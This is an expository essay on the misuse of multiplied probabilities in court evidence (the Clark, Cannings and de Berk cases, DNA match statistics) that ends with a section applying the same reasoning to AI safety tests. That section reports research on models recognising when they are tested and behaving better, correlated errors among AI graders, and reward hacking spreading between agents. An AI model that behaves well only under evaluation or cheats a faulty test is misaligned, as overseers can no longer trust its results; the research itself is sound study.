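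The figure most plausibly made some jurors more confident in a medical case they were already taking seriously. That could have changed the outcome, because the verdicts against Clark were 10 to 2, the smallest majority that English law allows for a jury of twelve.

### The case against Meadow

Clark's father complained to the General Medical Council about Meadow's evidence. In July 2005 a disciplinary panel found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct and ordered his removal from the medical register. Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet, had publicly argued that, on the facts and in fairness, the panel should find Meadow not guilty.

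Meadow appealed to the High Court, where Mr Justice Collins overturned the finding in February 2006. Witnesses in England could not be sued over what they said in court, and Collins thought this immunity should partly extend to disciplinary proceedings, an argument Meadow's lawyers had not made. The Court of Appeal's *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006) quotes him as wanting experts to know that they would not be punished for evidence they gave honestly and in good faith. Under his ruling, a judge who thought an expert had fallen far below the proper standard could still refer the expert to a professional body, but a complaint from a party to the case, or from anyone else upset by the evidence, could not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

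Collins accepted that some experts might escape punishment because the court failed to notice their mistakes, but he thought this "more theoretical than real". The problem seems to have been real in Clark's own case, where the trial judge let the jury hear the figure and the judges at the first appeal repeated part of Meadow's reasoning without criticism. Clark's father made the complaint, so the council could not have acted on it under Collins's rule.

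The Attorney General intervened to argue that experts had no such immunity. In October 2006 the Court of Appeal agreed, as the Judicial Communications Office reported, and held that the council had been entitled to hear the case. But Lord Justice Auld and Lord Justice Thorpe held that Meadow was not guilty of serious professional misconduct. Sir Anthony Clarke, the senior judge, dissented. By then the council was no longer asking the court to strike Meadow off.

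Solicitors Journal's *Expert immunity after GMC v Meadow* explains the majority's decision. There was no evidence that Meadow had intended to mislead the jury or had deliberately given less than his best. The disciplinary panel itself had found that he acted in good faith and misinterpreted the statistics, which it considered an easy and common mistake.

The record of the case supports the panel on this last point. Barristers on both sides had the CESDI text, yet the defence did not object to the figure. Two sets of appeal judges also made statistical mistakes. An expert witness should meet a higher standard than the lawyers, especially on a number he chose to present, and Meadow left out the warnings in the report he was quoting. But the mistake reached the jury because several safeguards failed, and ending one doctor's career would not have fixed them.

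### Three deaths in one family

In April 2002 a jury in Winchester convicted Angela Cannings of murdering two of her sons, Jason and Matthew. Her first child, Gemma, had also died in infancy, and a fourth, Jade, had survived an episode in which she stopped breathing. Meadow gave evidence against Cannings but did not repeat the 1 in 73 million figure. Her barrister, Michael Mansfield, argued on appeal that Meadow had nevertheless implied a statistic to the jury.

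The Court of Appeal quashed Angela Cannings's convictions in December 2003. In *R v Cannings* (2004), the judges described two ways of thinking about three unexplained deaths in a family. The first is to rule out every known natural cause and then conclude, because such a series is so rare, that the mother probably killed the children. The judges compared this to saying that lightning does not strike three times in the same place. The second is to accept that the series is rare but still treat the deaths as unexplained, and possibly natural, unless there is positive evidence of harm. The judges held that a criminal court must take the second, more cautious approach.

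They pointed out that jurors' starting point also affects how they interpret the rest of the evidence. If a juror has already decided that three natural deaths are too unlikely, any odd behaviour by the mother seems to confirm her guilt, even though the same behaviour would look like shock and grief if the deaths were natural. Odd behaviour is weak evidence because it is common under both explanations, but jurors who start out nearly certain of guilt may not notice how little it adds.

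The judges also had new evidence from the CONI study, which was not yet published. In each of two families, two babies had died of the same inherited condition, which doctors identified or confirmed only after a third child was born with it. One of the babies who died had broken ribs, which the researchers attributed to resuscitation. A few years earlier, doctors could not have explained any of these deaths, and the parents might have come under suspicion.

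The judges' rule was about proof, and they still said that three deaths in a mother's sole care rightly caused suspicion and required the most rigorous investigation. They said that treating the deaths as isolated incidents would be an affront to common sense. Ruling out the known natural causes makes murder somewhat more likely, because fewer alternatives are left. How much more likely depends on how many babies die of causes that medicine has not yet discovered, and nobody had a reliable figure for that.

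The drawback is that a parent who smothers several babies and leaves no trace may go unpunished, and Sesardic's estimates suggest that such parents exist. The judges accepted this risk because they thought much about infant death was still unknown. One professor had told them that paediatricians now had a "fashion" for assuming that after more than one sudden death, the next must be deliberate. The judges replied, "If that is the fashion, it must now cease."

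The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, ordered a review of past convictions for killing babies and young children, and announced in December 2004 that 28 of the 297 cases gave cause for concern. The following April the Court of Appeal quashed Donna Anthony's convictions for murdering her two babies. LCCSA's *R v Donna Anthony* (2005) gives the reason as doubt about the expert medical evidence on how rarely more than one cot death occurs in a family. Meadow had misled Clark's jury on the same subject.

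### New rules for experts

Criminal courts in England and Wales now require experts to summarise the range of opinion on a disputed question and explain why they hold their own view. Under that rule, Meadow would have had to tell the court that other specialists thought SIDS recurred in families, and why he disagreed. In 2011 the Supreme Court went further than the Meadow ruling and held that clients could sue their own expert witnesses for negligence.

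The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in the same year that judges should admit expert opinion in criminal trials only if it was reliable enough. The government did not pass the Commission's proposed law, but new court rules and directions adopted much of it from 2014. Judges deciding whether to admit an opinion should consider the quality of the data behind it, whether the expert has explained how safe any inference is, and whether the expert has allowed for the margin of uncertainty. Meadow's evidence would have done badly on the last two, because he gave no range for the 1 in 8,543 and did not mention that squaring it assumed independence.

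These rules work only if a lawyer or a judge notices the problem. The Society first asked for statisticians to give statistical evidence, but later put much of its effort into teaching lawyers too. The *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019), produced by the Council of the Inns of Court and the Society, includes guidelines for experts, sections on likelihood ratios and Bayesian reasoning, and case studies from criminal, family, medical negligence and planning law. A barrister who had studied these topics in 1999 would have been more likely to ask Meadow, before the jury heard the figure, how he knew that the two deaths were independent.

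In 2022 the Society published a report on health workers suspected of murdering patients. Chivers (2024), in *The danger of convicting with statistics*, quotes its warning that these cases involve "at least two levels of uncertainty". As in other criminal cases, there may be doubt about whether the accused committed the crime. When suspicion begins with an unusual number of deaths on a ward, investigators may also not know whether there was a crime at all. That was the main question in the trials of Clark and Cannings too.

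## Later court evidence: hospital deaths and DNA profiles

In March 2003, two months after Clark's release, judges in The Hague sentenced the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders of patients. They had heard that an innocent nurse had only a 1 in 342 million chance of being on duty for as many emergencies as she was. That figure also came from multiplying probabilities. Another court acquitted her in 2010. Forensic scientists also multiply probabilities to estimate how rare a DNA profile is, and often get figures far smaller than 1 in 342 million. Courts accept those figures largely because geneticists measured how much the multiplied frequencies depend on each other and corrected for that dependence.

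### Three wards

De Berk worked at the Juliana Children's Hospital, where colleagues had been gossiping about her. In 2001 a baby in her care died suddenly. Hospital officials reviewed earlier deaths and resuscitations and decided several were suspicious. Investigators then added records from two wards of the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked some years before.

Henk Elffers, a law psychologist with a mathematics degree, analysed the records for the prosecution. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) reprints his data. An incident was an emergency in which a patient needed resuscitation.

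| | Juliana | Red Cross 41 | Red Cross 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of at least that many | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 73 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers calculated the bottom row by treating the incidents as if they had been assigned to shifts at random. At the children's hospital, the first incident had a 142 in 1,029 chance of falling in one of de Berk's shifts, the second a 141 in 1,028 chance, and so on for all eight.

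He then multiplied the result for the children's hospital by 27, because 27 nurses worked on the ward and any of them might have stood out, which gave about 1 in 335,000. He made no such correction for the other two wards because de Berk was already a suspect by then. He multiplied the three figures to get 1 in 342 million.

Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, objected that the number 27 was arbitrary. If a man wins the lottery, you can ask how likely it was that someone in his street, town or province would win, and the answers are very different. Elffers could equally have corrected for every nurse in the hospital or in the country. A more serious problem was that he tested the suspicion on the same children's hospital data that had raised it.

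### Why p-values cannot be multiplied

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if only chance is at work. When only chance is at work, a p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is 0.1 or less about one time in ten.

To find out how unusual a product of two p-values is, you have to count every pair of results that would give a product at least as small. Suppose a nurse has a p-value of 0.1 in each of two independent wards, so the product is 0.01. Chance alone would put her at 0.1 or less in both wards only once in 100 times. But 0.02 and 0.5 also multiply to 0.01, as do 0.01 and 1, so chance would give a product of 0.01 or less more often than that.

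If the first p-value is 0.01 or less, any second value will do. If the first is some larger number u, the second must be no more than 0.01/u. Adding up these chances over all values of u gives a general formula for a product of q or less:

P(product ≤ q) = q × (1 − ln q)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula, chance alone gives a product of 0.01 or less about 5.6 per cent of the time. Reading the product as a p-value therefore makes the evidence look more than five times as strong as it is, even though the wards are independent.

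Multiplying the p-values from separate wards distorts the result more with each ward added. Meester and colleagues used the example of a nurse with an ordinary record in 100 wards, but ten wards are enough to show the problem. A p-value of 0.5 is unremarkable, yet ten of them multiply to 1 in 1,024. Elffers had said he would reject chance as an explanation below 1 in 1,000, so he would have rejected it here, although chance produces a product at least that small about 84 per cent of the time. As Gill and colleagues pointed out, this method makes a nurse who works in several hospitals more likely to be accused than one who stays in the same place.

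The statistician R. A. Fisher had published a remedy long before. You multiply the p-values, then work out how often chance would give a product that small. For three p-values the formula is q × (1 + L + L²/2), where q is the product and L is −ln q, and it turns 1 in 342 million into about 1 in 1.6 million. (*Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) gives 1 in 1,000 for Fisher's method, but that does not follow from Elffers's three figures.) Omitting the second step made the number about 200 times too small, but most judges would still find 1 in 1.6 million damning.

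A p-value is also not the probability that chance was the explanation, and treating it as one is the prosecutor's fallacy. Elffers did not make this mistake and told the court that his figure did not prove murder. He suggested that de Berk might be a bad nurse or have had harder shifts, or that someone might be trying to frame her. The 2003 judgment is ambiguous on this point. But Meester and one of his co-authors, Michiel van Lambalgen, gave evidence for the defence at the appeal, and their article reports that the appeal judges did confuse the two probabilities.

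### Why some nurses see more emergencies

Elffers assumed that every shift on a ward was equally likely to have an incident, whichever nurse was on duty. The two Red Cross wards show how misleading it can be to treat shifts as alike. Ward 42 had incidents about three times as often as ward 41, and de Berk worked almost entirely on ward 42. If you pool the two wards, the chance that she would be present for at least six of their 19 incidents is less than half of 1 per cent. Meester and colleagues calculated that it rises to 2.2 per cent if you keep the wards separate. (They used a corrected figure of three shifts for her on ward 41.)

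A shift on ward 42 was more likely to include an incident and also more likely to include de Berk, so her presence would be correlated with incidents even if she had no effect on any patient. Elffers analysed the wards separately, but differences between shifts on the same ward can create the same kind of correlation, and he had no data on those differences.

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a Royal Statistical Society report by Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), describes several innocent reasons why deaths may rise or coincide with one nurse's shifts. In one hospital most deaths happened in the morning, so a nurse who often worked mornings would see more of them. Senior nurses get harder tasks, and De Berk had been promoted quickly. At about the same time, managers began moving babies with genetic defects from intensive care to her ward. A careful nurse may also check patients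 more often and discover an emergency that a colleague would have left for the next shift. On an English ward for newborns, a rise in deaths began when the supplier of milk formula changed.

Some of these differences stay with a nurse when she changes jobs. If she calls a doctor sooner than her colleagues do, or usually looks after the sickest patients, she will probably have more recorded incidents in every hospital where she works. Her p-values from different wards are then not independent, and even Fisher's method gives a combined p-value that is too small.

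Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong tried to allow for this by giving each nurse a personal incident rate. They set the average at 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts, which makes 3.13 incidents in de Berk's 201 shifts, and assumed that the rates followed an exponential distribution, in which many nurses have low rates and a few have very high ones. Incidents are independent once you know the nurse's rate. Averaging over all the possible rates gives:

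P(at least k incidents) = (m / (1 + m))^k

With m = 3.13 and k = 14, the chance is 1 in 49.

This is the same reasoning that applies to families with unequal risks of cot death, except that it involves 14 events and not two. An exponential distribution has a variance equal to the square of its average, so the recurrence ratio is 2. The table also shows the results if nurses do not differ at all, and if their rates vary half as much. (The middle row uses a gamma distribution, a more flexible relative of the exponential.)

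| Standard deviation of nurses' rates | Recurrence ratio | Chance of 14 or more incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 in 183,000 |
| Half the average | 1.25 | 1 in 720 |
| Equal to the average | 2 | 1 in 49 |

A recurrence ratio of 1.25 would have made two deaths 25% more likely in the Clark case, but over 14 incidents the same ratio makes the result about 250 times as likely.

The researchers assumed a large variation between nurses, though they called it "modest". With an exponential distribution, two out of three randomly chosen pairs of nurses have incident rates that differ at least twofold, and nearly one pair in five has rates that differ at least tenfold. Nobody had measured the real variation. The researchers also included de Berk's own incidents when they calculated the average, and leaving those out lowers the chance from 1 in 49 to about 1 in 640. Green and colleagues cite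 a chance as high as 1 in 25. All these figures depend heavily on their assumptions, so none is a good estimate of how unusual her record was. But Elffers's assumption that nurses did not differ was no better supported.

The records were unreliable too. People who already suspected de Berk had compiled them, partly from memory and without a fixed definition of an incident. If they had overlooked six incidents outside her shifts at the children's hospital, the true figure there would be about 1 in 6,300, not 1 in 9 million. They had left out quite a few, and one incident first attributed to de Berk had happened while she was on holiday.

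### The acquittal

In June 2004 the appeal judges increased de Berk's convictions to seven murders and three attempted murders. They wrote that their verdict did not rely on any statistical calculation. However, they treated toxicology as proof of one poisoning, then relied on that and on her presence at the other incidents to find the rest proved. Several medical experts had classed incidents as suspicious because she was there, so using their opinions as well as her attendance record counted the same coincidence twice.

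The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to weigh all the evidence together. Meester and colleagues set out his calculation. He started with odds of 1 to 100,000 that de Berk was a murderer and multiplied them by four likelihood ratios: 7,000 for the incidents, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a "compulsion", and 1/2 because she had never confessed. This gave odds of 8.75 to 1, or a probability of guilt of about 90 per cent, which he did not think was enough to convict her.

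Meester and colleagues complained that he had no basis for his numbers, and he had assumed that the pieces of evidence were independent. But his calculation does show how much the probability of guilt depended on the toxicology. Without the factor of 50 for that evidence, the probability drops to 15 per cent.

Metta de Noo, a doctor whose sister-in-law was the chief paediatrician at the children's hospital, began to doubt the medical evidence against de Berk and persuaded her brother, the philosopher Ton Derksen, to help. Their book won wide support among academics, and the Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008. New analysis undermined the claim that de Berk had poisoned a baby with digoxin, a heart drug, and in April 2010 she was acquitted of all charges. According to Gill and colleagues, the judges congratulated the nurses, including de Berk, on their efforts to save patients whose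 lives had been shortened by medical errors.

As in Clark's second appeal, the medical evidence mattered most in the end. But statisticians had helped keep the case in the news, and Gill had given evidence to the committee that considered whether to reopen it.

### Multiplying DNA frequencies

A DNA profile records which variants a person has at a set of sites in the genome. Everyone has two copies of each site, one from each parent. If a variant has a frequency of p, then under the product rule a proportion p² of people have two copies of it. If another variant has a frequency of q, the proportion with one copy of each is 2pq, because either parent could have supplied either variant. Sites on different chromosomes pass from parent to child independently, so analysts multiply the results across sites. The product is the match probability, the chance that an unrelated person has the same profile.

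Analysts multiply the frequencies of the variants in a DNA profile because they cannot estimate the whole profile's frequency by counting. There are trillions of possible profiles, and hardly any appear in a given database. But a sample of a few hundred people is enough to estimate how common each variant is.

The product rule fails if the population contains groups with different ancestry. Suppose two groups of equal size seldom intermarry, and a variant has a frequency of 5 per cent in one and 15 per cent in the other. The average is 10 per cent, so the product rule predicts that 1 per cent of people have two copies. The true proportion is the average of 0.25 and 2.25 per cent, which is 1.25 per cent. Shared ancestry is the common cause. It can also link different sites, because someone with one variant typical of a group is more likely to have others.

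### The dispute of the early 1990s

In 1991 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl argued that courts should not rely on the product rule until much more data was available. *Forensic genetics through the lens of Lewontin* (Jobling, 2022) recounts the dispute. Lewontin and Hartl thought that broad categories such as "Caucasian" probably concealed groups that married among themselves and had different variant frequencies. It was not clear whether multiplying the frequencies would help the prosecution or the defence. They proposed instead counting how often the whole profile appeared in a database. If it had never appeared, analysts would assume a frequency of 1 divided by the size of the database.

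Critics of counting matches in a database replied that it would make almost every profile look implausibly common and ruin DNA evidence. With a database of 500 people, the estimated frequency of a profile not found in it would be 1 in 500, whether the match covered four sites or forty. The National Academies' *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992) describes a Manhattan murder investigation in which the estimates ranged from 1 in 500, by counting matches, to 1 in 739 billion, by multiplying the frequencies at each site.

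Geneticists could test the objection. If two sites are independent, you can multiply their match rates to predict how many pairs of people in a database will match at both. *Population Genetics*, a chapter in the National Academies' second report (1996), compares such predictions with the matches found in a large American database.

| Group | Two-site matches found | Predicted | Three-site matches found | Predicted |
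|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 33,131 | 33,013 | 291 | 321 |
| Black | 5,246 | 5,137 | 39 | 35 |
| Hispanic | 1,609 | 1,568 | 25 | 18 |
| American Indian | 2,320 | 1,964 | 66 | 32 |
| East Asian | 864 | 830 | 13 | 6 |

For white Americans, the prediction for two sites was wrong by only 0.4 per cent. American Indians had twice as many three-site matches as expected, which the committee attributed to differences between tribes. So Lewontin and Hartl had identified a real problem, but it was small in the largest groups. Hartl and other researchers also reported a marked difference between people of Finnish and Italian descent, but part of it came from copying errors and from sampling the same people more than once.

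Most forensic scientists came to regard the dispute as settled, though Lewontin never agreed. Jobling thinks the compromises that ended it lacked rigour and that the same questions come up again with each new technique.

### Correcting for shared ancestry

In *DNA profile match probability calculation*, Balding and Nichols (1994) proposed a correction for shared ancestry that many laboratories still use. They argued that ignoring shared ancestry was consistently unfair to innocent suspects, although the effect was usually small.

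If an innocent suspect and the real culprit come from the same community, the suspect's profile is evidence about which variants are common there, as *Encoding of low-quality DNA profiles as genotype probability matrices* (2016) explains. So the court needs the probability that another person has the profile given that the suspect has it, which is higher than the profile's frequency in the whole population.

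The correction uses a number called θ (theta), which measures how much variant frequencies differ between groups within the population. It is 0 if they do not differ. Suppose you have already seen n copies of a site, and k of them were a variant with an overall frequency of p. The chance that the next copy is the same variant is:

[kθ + (1 − θ)p] / [1 + (n − 1)θ]

Suppose θ is 0.03 and a suspect has one copy each of two different variants at a site, each with a frequency of 0.1. Given those two copies, the chance that another person's first copy is the first variant is 0.127/1.03, or 0.123. If it is, three copies have now been seen and only one is the second variant, so the chance that the person's other copy is the second variant is 0.127/1.06, or 0.120. The copies could come in either order, so the probability of a match is twice the product of these chances, or 0.0295, compared with 0.02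 under the product rule.

Balding and Nichols's formula for a site with two different variants, with frequencies p and q, puts these steps together:

match probability = 2 × [θ + (1 − θ)p] × [θ + (1 − θ)q] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)]

This is the chain rule, and each probability takes account of the copies already seen. The correction is larger when the suspect has two copies of the same variant. If that variant has a frequency of 0.1, the correction raises the match probability from 0.01 to 0.027.

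Small corrections at each site produce a large correction when the figures for all the sites are multiplied together. The table shows the effect for a profile with 13 sites like the one in the example, where each site has two variants and each variant has a frequency of 0.1.

| θ | One site | 13 sites | Increase over 13 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 1 in 1.2 × 10²² | None |
| 0.01 | 0.0231 | 1 in 1.9 × 10²¹ | 6-fold |
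| 0.03 | 0.0295 | 1 in 7.6 × 10¹⁹ | 160-fold |

The 1996 committee considered 0.01 a cautious value for cities and 0.03 suitable for isolated villages, while typical estimates for white and black Americans were about 0.002. The National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) states a policy of erring in favour of the defendant when in doubt. *Worldwide Estimates Relative to Five Continental-Scale Populations* (Steele, Syndercombe Court and Balding, 2014) compared many populations around the world and again found low values overall.

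Geneticists could make this correction because they had measured how common the variants were and tested whether the sites were independent. Where they were unsure, they chose a θ that made a match look more common than it probably was. Meadow made no allowance for the risks that brothers share, and Elffers had no measure of how nurses differ. In de Berk's case, the equivalent of a cautious θ would have been to measure how much incident rates vary between nurses, then assume somewhat more variation.

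### Brothers and other close relatives

θ allows for distant shared ancestry, but not for a brother. Two brothers have a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting the same two copies of a site from their parents, in which case they are certain to match. There is a 1 in 2 chance that they share one copy, and they then match only if the other copy happens to be the right variant, which has a probability of 0.1 in the example. In the remaining quarter of cases, a brother is no more likely to match than a stranger. The total is:

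1/4 + 1/2 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.02 = 0.305

Across 13 such sites, a brother has about a 1 in 5 million chance of matching, while a stranger's chance is 1 in 7.6 × 10¹⁹ even with θ at 0.03. DNA-VIEW's *Realistic matching odds* puts the odds against a match at about 10¹⁴ for a typical American profile, but at perhaps 10⁶ if the source could be the suspect's brother.

The 1996 committee thought that other writers had exaggerated the importance of unknown relatives, since one or two relatives in a large population would hardly change the match probability. That was reasonable for profiles with four sites. If the possible sources were one brother and 10 million strangers, you would expect about eight strangers to match at four sites like these, while the brother would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of matching. But with 13 sites, the brother is more than a million times as likely to match as all the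 strangers put together.

The committee recommended obtaining DNA from any relative who might be the source or, if that is impossible, calculating the relative's match probability separately.

Jobling wrote in 2022 that laboratories still widely followed the 1996 recommendations on rare variants and θ. Laboratories now use about 20 sites, and the match probability can be as low as 1 in 10²⁶. In *Evaluating Methods to Correct for Population Stratification when Estimating Paternity Indexes* (2012), Toscanini, Garcia-Magariños and colleagues described the θ correction, under another name, as the only one that forensic scientists recommend. Software for analysing mixed samples and family relationships can also apply this correction. *Combining allele frequency uncertainty and population substructure corrections in forensic DNA calculations* (2015) proposes a way to combine it with an allowance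 for the limited size of the database.

When match probabilities are this small, a false match is much more likely to result from a mistake in collecting or testing the samples than from coincidence. As with a mistaken description in Collins, the rate of such mistakes limits how strong the evidence can be, however many sites the laboratory tests.

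## Multiplying warning signs about an AI system

Companies test AI systems for dangerous behaviour before releasing them, for example by checking whether a system deceives people or sabotages its work. A danger indicator is a test result or observation that is more probable if a system is dangerous than if it is not. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two indicators found in the same system is valid only if the indicators are independent among dangerous systems and also among harmless ones.

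The chain rule has a version for likelihood ratios that holds either way:

ratio for A and B = ratio for A × ratio for B given A

The last term is the probability of B among dangerous systems that have already shown A, divided by the probability of B among harmless systems that have already shown A. Using the ratio for B across all systems instead repeats Meadow's error of squaring the probability of one death to get the probability of two.

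### Two alarms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two tests flags 80 per cent of dangerous systems and 8 per cent of harmless ones. Each test then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and multiplying the two ratios gives 100. If 1 system in 100 is dangerous, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so a system that sets off both tests seems to have about a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous.

Suppose that 5 per cent of harmless systems share a quirk, perhaps a melodramatic way of writing that both tests misclassify as hostility. The quirk sets off each test 90 per cent of the time. The overall false alarm rate stays at 8 per cent if the other harmless systems set off each test 3.7 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for 100,000 systems if the tests are otherwise independent.

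| Type of system | Number | Number that set off both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 640 |
| Harmless, with the quirk | 4,950 | 4,010 |
| Harmless, without it | 94,050 | 128 |

Only 640 of the 4,778 systems with two alarms are dangerous, or about 13 per cent. The first alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 10, which raises the probability from 1 per cent to 9. The second multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because a harmless system that has set off one test has a 52 per cent chance of setting off the other. The true joint likelihood ratio is therefore about 15.

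A third alarm from a similar test would make danger slightly less likely. Nearly all the harmless systems with two alarms have the quirk, so they would set off the third almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for dangerous systems. The joint ratio would fall from 15 to 14, while the naive product would rise to 1,000.

Looking for the quirk would be far more useful. Suppose it is as common among dangerous systems as among safe ones and makes no difference to the dangerous systems' results. When engineers examine a system with two alarms, the probability of danger rises to 83 per cent if they rule out the quirk and falls below 1 per cent if they find it.

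The calculation also assumed that the tests are independent among dangerous systems, but this assumption has little effect here. If each test catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems, between 60 and 80 per cent of those systems must trigger both, so the joint ratio stays between 14 and 19. Dependence between the tests among dangerous systems matters much more when both results are clean.

### Two clean results

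The same tests pass 92 per cent of harmless systems and 20 per cent of dangerous ones, so a clean result favours safety by 4.6 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for two clean results gives 21 to 1.

But suppose 15 per cent of dangerous systems can recognise a test and behave well in both. The rest must then pass each test only 6 per cent of the time, and about 15.3 per cent of all dangerous systems pass both. If the tests are independent among harmless systems, 84.6 per cent of them pass both. A harmless system is therefore about 5.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass both, and the second clean result has barely changed the odds. Starting from a 1 per cent prior, the chance that the system is dangerous is about 1 in 550, whereas the naive calculation gives 1 in 2,100.

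More tests of the same kind could not raise the ratio above 1/0.15, or about 6.7, because at least 15 per cent of dangerous systems would pass however many tests there were. Ignoring dependence here makes a system look too safe, the opposite of the error in the first example.

Nobody knows the real equivalent of the 15 per cent, but current AI models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish records of 413 tests from records of 333 real uses. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that, in every one, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from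 ordinary ones with a score above 0.7.

Both results concern the ability to recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may still behave the same way. However, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising tests, and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. The AI developer Anthropic found signs that its model recognised some of its simulated tests. It chose its main case studies from runs in which the model did not mention being tested, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

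### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use AI models to grade other models' behaviour. If two graders tend to miss the same problems, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers can measure this dependence fairly directly by testing the graders on questions with known answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, whereas random guesses among the wrong options would match 13 per cent of the time. For another set of 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

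Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since the same wrong option may mislead every model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou allowed for misleading options by checking how often other models chose them. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most in structure as for the most similar pairs, so variety reduced the problem but did not remove it.

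A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The odds that a unanimous verdict was right were therefore about 10 to 1 rather than 10,000 to 1.

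Kohli deliberately made that test hard by including many sentences on which people disagreed. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But shared difficulty accounted for only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall when he sorted the sentences into three levels of difficulty, and for 13.5 per cent when he used ten levels.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked panels of models which of two responses was better. The table gives their results for the same 400 pairs of responses. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download, and the "leading" models include the three Gemini models as well as GPT, Claude and Grok.

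| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For a pair of judges, this is a recurrence ratio, and it exceeds the best estimate for cot deaths, which is about 4. If one of these judges is wrong about a pair of responses, another has roughly a 60 per cent chance of being wrong too, compared with the usual 8 per cent.

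Even so, those three gave the most accurate verdicts in the table. A panel of weaker judges can have a higher number of effective votes and still be wrong more often, so independence is not a reason to prefer bad evidence. The number of effective votes measures only how much extra confidence the judges' agreement justifies.

### Do the warning signs themselves go together?

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models for 37 kinds of behaviour, including deception, sabotage and flattery, in 904 realistic scenarios. Models that did badly on one behaviour usually did badly on others. The average correlation was 0.54, and a single underlying factor accounted for 60 per cent of the variation. Only self-preservation went slightly against this pattern.

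One AI model graded every scenario, so any bias it had could have affected many of the scores at once. However, its grades had a correlation of 0.84 with those of human raters on a sample of 50 scenarios, so the grader is unlikely to have produced most of the pattern.

A study at OpenAI, another developer, found much weaker links. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared the results of 33 tests across 13 of the company's models. The average correlation was 0.11, and the largest factor accounted for 28 per cent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 per cent when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Even two tests of reward hacking (cheating to earn a passing score) were not strongly correlated. The models all came from one company and may have differed less than those in the other study, which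 would tend to weaken the correlations. The names of two tests are therefore not enough to establish whether they duplicate each other or are independent.

General ability is an obvious candidate for a common cause. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between their main factor and a measure of capability. But *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that the link between capability and misalignment scores shrank in magnitude from 0.45 to 0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40. Within individual companies, the link averaged close to zero.

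None of these correlations proves that multiplying would be wrong. If some models are more dangerous than others, good tests should flag the same ones. Multiplying is wrong if the test results still depend on each other among equally dangerous models. To measure that dependence, researchers need many models that they already know are dangerous or harmless.

Twenty-four models would be far too few to tell whether the two tests are independent. If all of them were harmless and 5 per cent of such models had the invented quirk, you would expect one model to set off both tests. If the tests were independent, you would expect 0.15. Researchers studying second cot deaths faced the same difficulty, even with thousands of families to follow.

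### When one agent copies another

AI systems can also influence each other directly, as bereaved parents' extra care can change the risk to a second baby. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed. The agents could report the fault, and their instructions forbade them to cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer that the test required.

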